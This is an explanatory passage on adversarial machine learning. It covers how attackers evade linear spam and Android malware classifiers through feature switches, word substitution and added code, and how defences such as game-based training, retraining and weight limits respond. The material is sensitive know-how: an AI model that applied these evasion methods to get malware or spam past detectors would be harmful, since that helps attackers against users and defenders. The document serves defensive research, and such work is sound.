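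If r is 0 for every item, this is ordinary classification. If every item wants the opposite of its true label, it is evasion with a limit on the cost. The question is whether a defender can still learn a good linear classifier when preferences are mixed.

The first concerns the amount of training data needed, which grows in proportion to the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers with d features, it is d + 1. Sundaram and colleagues count the possible combinations after every item has made its best reply. If the cost of a change depends only on the change and not on the starting point, the VC dimension is still at most d + 1, whatever the preferences. For the Spambase emails, which have 57 features, it would be at most 58 even with strategic behaviour.

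If each item may have its own cost function, the dimension is infinite even with two features, and no number of training items is enough in general. The restrained attack of Zhou and colleagues is of this kind, because the share of the gap that a feature may close depends on where it starts, so the guarantee of d + 1 does not cover it. The AD-SVM may still be able to learn from data, since its limits follow one particular formula and the infinite dimension result allows arbitrary ones.

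The second part concerns computing time, and here preferences matter:

| Preferences | Same cost function for all items | Each item has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Every item wants the opposite of its true label | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Every innocuous item prefers +1 more than any malicious item does | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Any preferences | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Even without an attacker, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard when no hyperplane separates the data. The favourable entries therefore presumably apply when some classifier makes no errors after the attackers respond.

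Email falls under the second row if all senders want delivery and every spammer wants it more than any legitimate sender does. If delivery is worth 1 to each spammer and 0.5 to each newsletter publisher, then r is -1 for spam and -0.5 for newsletters, so newsletters have the higher r, as the condition requires. A single publisher who values delivery at 2 would violate the condition, and the defender would lose the guarantee of training the filter in polynomial time.

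### How much the defender has to know

The usual reply to Brückner and Scheffer is that worst-case training requires less knowledge of the attacker. A limit on δ protects equally well against a spammer who wants to sell something and a vandal who wants to fill people's inboxes. A defender who models the attacker's goals has to specify the attacker's loss, the penalty he incurs for each change and how much each message matters to him. If any of these is wrong, the actual attacker may choose an attack that the training did not cover. Brückner and Scheffer gave every message the same importance for lack of better information.

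But a limit is also an assumption about the attacker, and the defender needs some basis for choosing it. A limit of 2.5 is right for a spammer who gains 1 per message and pays 0.4 per unit of distance. If he starts to earn 2 per message, he can profitably move a message by up to 5, and a filter trained for 2.5 will miss some of his mail whether the defender wrote the assumption as a limit or as a pay-off. A defender who trains for the worst case doesn't have to guess the attacker's motive, but must still guess how far he will go.

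Brückner and Scheffer's experiments suggest that wrongly assuming a hostile attacker does much less harm than ignoring attackers. Their worst-case filter was significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 50 comparisons and significantly worse in 8. The SVM trained against the worst rescaling of features was significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 64 comparisons and significantly worse in 2.

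## Features that can only be switched, swapped or left alone

Many filters record only whether something is present, such as a word in an email, a permission in an app or a call to a system function. Such a feature is either 1 or 0, so the attacker can only switch it or leave it alone. He cannot move it part of the way to a target, although most of the models so far assume that he can.

### What yes-or-no features break

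The restrained attack of Zhou and colleagues already had trouble with values of zero, and every difference between binary features involves a zero. If the target is a single legitimate message, the relative gap is 1 for every word that occurs in only one of the two messages. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the attacker may close half of each gap, which leaves every such word half present. Switching half of the words instead can change the score by a different amount. If two words add 3 points and 1 point to a message's score, removing half of each lowers the score by 2, while removing only the first word lowers it by 3.

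The rule for finding the lowest-cost attack, which is to start with the largest drop in score per unit of cost, can fail too. Suppose a message scores 2.9, and deleting one word lowers the score by 2 at a cost of 1, while deleting another lowers it by 3 at a cost of 2. An attacker following the rule deletes the first word, but the message is still blocked, so they delete the second as well, for a total cost of 3. Deleting only the second would have cost 2. Finding the lowest-cost combination of switches is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if all switches cost the same, because the attacker can start with the largest weights.

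If the attacker may switch any K features and wants the lowest possible score, the defender's training problem is still convex, as it was for the deletion attacks of Globerson and Roweis. It becomes hard when the attacker has his own costs and stops once his message gets past the classifier. Brückner and Scheffer could replace their attacker with an equation because his best reply changed smoothly with the weights. When features can only be switched, the best reply stays the same over a range of weights and then jumps to a different message, so there is no gradient to set to zero.

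### Swapping one word for another

Lowd and Meek's cost function charges the attacker for every changed feature. Replacing "money" with "cash" therefore counts as two changes, although the message means the same as before. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, give each feature i a class F_i of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or misspellings. The cost of turning x into x' is then

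c(x', x) = Σ_i min over switched j in F_i of a_i|x'_j - x_i|

where a_i is the importance of feature i to the attacker. The minimum covers only the members of the class that he has switched, and the term is zero if he has switched none. After the swap, "cash" has the value that "money" had before and the reverse, so both terms are zero and the swap is free. Deleting "money" without a replacement still costs a_i. Free swaps are a generous assumption, since a reader may distrust an email that advertises a "claerance" sale.

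Swaps make it risky to drop features from the model. Designers usually keep only the words that best separate the classes in the training data, which saves computation and reduces overfitting. If spammers have written "money" often and "cash" hardly ever, the filter will keep the first word and ignore the second. A spammer who then switches to "cash" removes a word that counted against him, and the filter has no feature for the new word.

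Li and Vorobeychik tested this on Enron emails, Ling-Spam and internet advertisements. They trained four kinds of classifier, including a linear SVM, on between 5 and 1,000 features. The simulated attacker had limited query and cost budgets. Without an attack, the error typically stopped falling after a certain number of features. Under attack, the best number of features tended to be higher, and larger classes of substitutes raised the error further. A designer who uses ordinary cross-validation to choose the number of features will therefore tend to choose too few.

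Their simplest defence replaces each class of interchangeable features with one feature that is 1 if any member is present, so swapping "money" for "cash" changes nothing. The defence often did significantly better than both of Brückner and Scheffer's filters on the Enron emails, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam.

The defence depends on how words are grouped into classes. A spammer can still use a substitute that the defender didn't list, and a class that is too broad merges unrelated words. In some tests, two words counted as equivalent if they differed in at most two letters, which would put "loan" and "lean" in the same class.

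### The attacker's problem

Li and Vorobeychik also built the attacker's reply into training, and they developed this approach further in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018). Every malicious training message stands for an attacker who would most like to send exactly that message. In the first of two models, he solves

minimise c(x', x) over all yes-or-no vectors x'

subject to f(x') ≤ 0 and c(x', x) ≤ B

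If no altered message gets through within the budget B, he sends the original.

In the second model, he weighs a lower score against the cost:

minimise min(0, f(x')) + c(x', x)

In the first term, the attacker gains only from the part of the score below zero. Because this problem is awkward to solve, Li and Vorobeychik minimise f(x') + c(x', x) instead, and let the attacker send the result only if it gets past the classifier. They claim that for continuous features and a convex score, this always gives either the best evasion or, if no evasion is worthwhile, the original message.

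The claim is wrong, because the substitute also counts lowering the score from its starting value to zero as a gain for the attacker. Suppose a message scores 3, and each of two switches lowers the score by 2 but subtracts 1.5 from the attacker's objective. Making both switches brings the score to -1, which adds 1 to the original objective but subtracts 3, so he should leave the message alone. Under the substitute he makes both switches. The same thing can happen with continuous features. A defender who trains against the substitute therefore prepares for some attacks that would not benefit the attacker.

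### The defender's programme

The defender wants the weights that do best after all the attackers have replied, which again makes the problem a Stackelberg game. To write the replies as constraints, Li and Vorobeychik list the candidate messages T_a that an attacker might send. The variable z_ai is 1 if attacker i chooses candidate a, and r_a is 1 if the filter lets candidate a through. For the first attack model, with c_ai as the cost of candidate a to attacker i, the programme is

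minimise Σ_innocuous max(0, 1 + f(x_i)) + Σ_malicious max(0, 1 - e_i) + ρ Σ_j |w_j|

subject to, for every attacker i and all candidates a and k,

Σ_a z_ai = 1

e_i = Σ_a z_ai f(T_a), with x_i in place of T_a if c_ai > B

Σ_a z_ai c_ai ≤ c_ki + M(1 - r_k)

(2r_a - 1) f(T_a) ≤ 0

z_ai and r_a equal to 0 or 1

The published programme uses the opposite signs, giving innocuous messages positive scores. The first constraint makes each attacker choose one candidate, and the second computes the score of what he sends. The third requires his choice to cost no more than any candidate that gets through. M is very large, so this requirement doesn't apply to blocked candidates, which have r_k = 0. The fourth sets r_a according to the sign of the score.

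The l1 penalty, which applies to the absolute weights, can be written with linear constraints and tends to set weights to zero. The programme therefore balances the benefit of dropping a feature against the opportunity this gives an attacker. The products of z_ai and w_j are not linear, but because z_ai is 0 or 1, each product can be replaced by a new variable that linear constraints force to equal 0 or w_j. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables are continuous and others are whole numbers.

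The published programme does not require the chosen candidate to get past the classifier. Suppose one candidate costs 1 and is blocked, while another costs 2 and passes, and both satisfy the cost constraint. The solver chooses z as well as w, so it will pick the blocked one, which is better for the defender. Adding the constraint z_ai ≤ r_a would prevent this if the attacker could also always send the original, at a cost slightly above the budget.

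### Making it tractable

Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million different messages, so with a thousand attackers the programme would have over a billion variables z_ai, each either 0 or 1. Li and Vorobeychik reduce the number of attackers by grouping the malicious messages into 100 clusters and using the mean of each cluster as a representative attacker. But the mean of yes-or-no vectors usually contains fractions, so a representative attacker may start from a vector that doesn't correspond to any possible message.

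The method keeps the list of candidates short by building it up gradually. It solves the programme with a few candidates, computes each representative's best attack on the resulting filter, adds these attacks to the list and solves again, until this produces no new attacks. Even so, it can handle only dozens of features.

For larger problems they use a retraining method, RAD, which they had introduced with a co-author in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016). The defender trains a classifier of any type, computes the best attack on it for each malicious message, adds the new attacks to the training data as malicious examples, and trains again. In their experiments, retraining usually ended after 5 to 20 rounds and worked with thousands of features.

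When RAD stops, the training data contain every attacker's best reply to the final filter, along with the original messages and all the earlier attacks. No loss is negative, so the total training loss is at least as large as the loss from the replies alone. RAD therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss the defender cares about. This guarantee holds only if the best replies are exact and the defender keeps the original messages instead of replacing them with altered ones. Replacing them at each small training step was safe for the AD-SVM because its training problem is convex.

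### An example with four words

A filter records whether a message contains "money", "cash", a link and "meeting". The training data are a spam message with "money" and a link (1, 0, 1, 0), a newsletter with only a link (0, 0, 1, 0) and a business letter with a link and "meeting" (0, 0, 1, 1). The spammer can swap "money" for "cash" at a cost of 0, delete "money" without a substitute at a cost of 3, delete the link at a cost of 2 or add "meeting" at a cost of 1. His budget is 2. The penalty ρ is 0.1, and the constant b is -1 in every solution.

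| Training | Weights | Spam score, original | Spam score after the swap | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | -1 | 0.2 |
| Game with the attacker | (2, just over 1, 0, 0) | 1 | Just over 0 | Just over 0.3 |
| Retraining (RAD) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| One feature for "money" or "cash" | 2 for the pair, 0 for the others | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

No training message contains "cash", so ordinary training gives the word no weight, and the swapped message gets through. In the game, the defender only needs the swapped message to score slightly above zero. The spammer then cannot get through within his budget, so he sends the original, which causes no loss. RAD treats the swapped message as a real training example and gives it a full score of 1, which requires a larger weight. Its objective of 0.4 is higher than the game's 0.3, but its filter has a safety margin that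 the game's filter lacks.

The ordinary filter would let through a legitimate letter that mentions cash and none of the other words, but all three defences would block it.

### Results on email and digits

In the 2014 tests, the game-based filter did better than ordinary SVMs and Brückner and Scheffer's filters on all three datasets. It used more features when the attacker had more queries. The 2018 paper by Li and Vorobeychik used Enron, Ling-Spam, Spambase and images of handwritten digits. The game-based filter again did significantly better than the same methods, as well as an SVM that penalises the largest weight. RAD did nearly as well as the game-based filter. Both papers give most results as plots, with few exact error rates.

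The simulated attackers in the main comparisons followed the attack model used in training, which favours the new methods. Li and Vorobeychik also tested RAD against attackers who behaved differently and found it fairly robust to several such differences.

### Keeping the meaning of a message

Another way to handle substitution is to stop recording individual words. Language models such as Google's BERT turn a text into an embedding, a list of continuous numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that point in similar directions. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) use embeddings to limit the attacker, who could generate any spam he liked in their earlier pessimistic game. He now starts from m real messages and must keep the cosine similarity between each altered embedding and its original above a threshold.

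An email warning that an account "has been compromised" illustrates why the attacker's changes need a limit. A rewording with "is in danger" evades the classifier and has a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters is even more effective against the classifier but has a similarity of only 0.735, so an unrestricted attacker would prefer it. A similarity threshold of 0.9 rules out the random letters and allows the rewording.

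For a linear classifier without a constant, like theirs, the threshold limits the angle by which the attacker can turn an embedding (about 26 degrees at 0.9, 8 degrees at 0.99 and 2.6 degrees at 0.999) but not the embedding's length. Once a message is on the innocuous side, making its embedding longer always lowers the attacker's loss further, so strictly speaking he often has no best reply, just as in the unrestricted model. There is also no guarantee that a readable message exists for every permitted embedding.

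Benfield and colleagues tested the restricted model on the same email and review collections as before, leaving out the reviews from 2013 and 2014. The restricted model beat ordinary logistic regression in every year on both collections when it used the best settings for each year, though a defender could not choose those settings in advance. Its best results were only slightly better than those of the unrestricted model.

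The restricted model's clearer gain was in consistency, with results that varied much less over 100 random starting points. This may be partly because tight limits keep the classifier close to the ordinary one, which supplies its starting weights. With two alterable messages and a threshold of 0.999, the median P4 score differed from that of ordinary logistic regression by less than 0.02 in every year. A looser threshold of 0.9 gave the worst median results, probably because it lets the attacker stray too far from what real spammers write.

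### Changes that must leave a working program

An email still works with misspelled words, but a malicious app may crash if a function is missing. Drebin detects Android malware by using a linear SVM to classify apps based on their permissions, system calls, network addresses and other strings. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* which of these features an attacker can change. Adding one is usually safe, since an app can request a permission it never uses or contain code that never runs. Removing a permission the app needs would break it. An attacker can hide a web address by encrypting it, but hiding system calls is riskier because Android closes an app whose code fails its checks.

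As with deletion attacks, an attacker who can make only a few changes benefits from large weights. Demontis and colleagues therefore limit every weight during training. Their Sec-SVM solves the ordinary SVM problem with one extra constraint:

l_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j for every feature j

The limits l_j and u_j can differ between features that are easy to change and features that are hard to change. Because large weights aren't allowed, training has to spread the evidence over many features. In tests, the largest absolute weight averaged 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, so an attacker's best single change did about a fifth as much damage.

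The experiments used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps and kept 10,000 of more than a million features. The attacker knew the weights, and every classifier had a false alarm rate of 1%. Changing two features reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while reducing the Sec-SVM's to that level took fifteen changes. The paper reports this as an improvement of about ten times, though it is closer to seven and a half. Without an attack, the Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

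No choice of weights can protect a classifier from an attacker who makes enough changes to imitate harmless apps. Such an attacker gave his malware almost the same features as the harmless apps, and no classifier could then distinguish the two.

### Later tests with real programs

These attacks changed the list of features and assumed that a matching app could be built. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) attacked Drebin's SVM and the Sec-SVM by changing the apps themselves, using pieces of code from harmless apps. According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), this produced a version of every malware sample that evaded detection in all four set-ups tested. Forcing the attacker to change more features did not protect the Sec-SVM, because one transplanted piece of code can add many features.

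Defences trained on simplified attacks can also fail against real ones. Tong and colleagues examined this for malicious PDF files in *Improving robustness of ML classifiers against realizable evasion attacks using conserved features*. Training against attacks on the feature list gave limited protection against attacks that produced working malware. Conserved features are those that an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware, so a model of the attack should leave them alone.

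Tests have since become stricter. A competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) uses about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, excludes any detector with a false alarm rate above 1%, and ranks the rest by how much malware they detect after 100 changes. A second track alters the app files themselves. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained an attack program to choose which harmless code to add, using only each detector's verdict. The program evaded seven Android detectors about four times in five on average. Training a detector on a version of this attack that had full access to it reduced the success rate of such attacks to below 17%. The protection weakened when the attacker obtained code that the defender had not trained on.

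Herzog and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the sum in the score, since enough harmless features can outweigh any amount of malicious evidence. A detector is safe against added features if adding one can never lower its score. A linear classifier meets this condition if it has no negative weights, and a defender could impose this on the Sec-SVM by setting every l_j to zero. But harmless features then no longer count in an app's favour, and an earlier detector of this kind lost about 13% of its detection rate.

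Their own detector, MalSets, replaces the sum with a maximum, so that harmless additions cannot dilute the strongest evidence. It also uses the text of each feature instead of checking a fixed list. A detector with a fixed list would ignore the 85% of distinct strings in their test period that did not occur in the training year. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded MalSets, and they report that it performed as well as the best detectors on unaltered apps. However, all five only added code, and the guarantee against dilution does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises a suspicious string.
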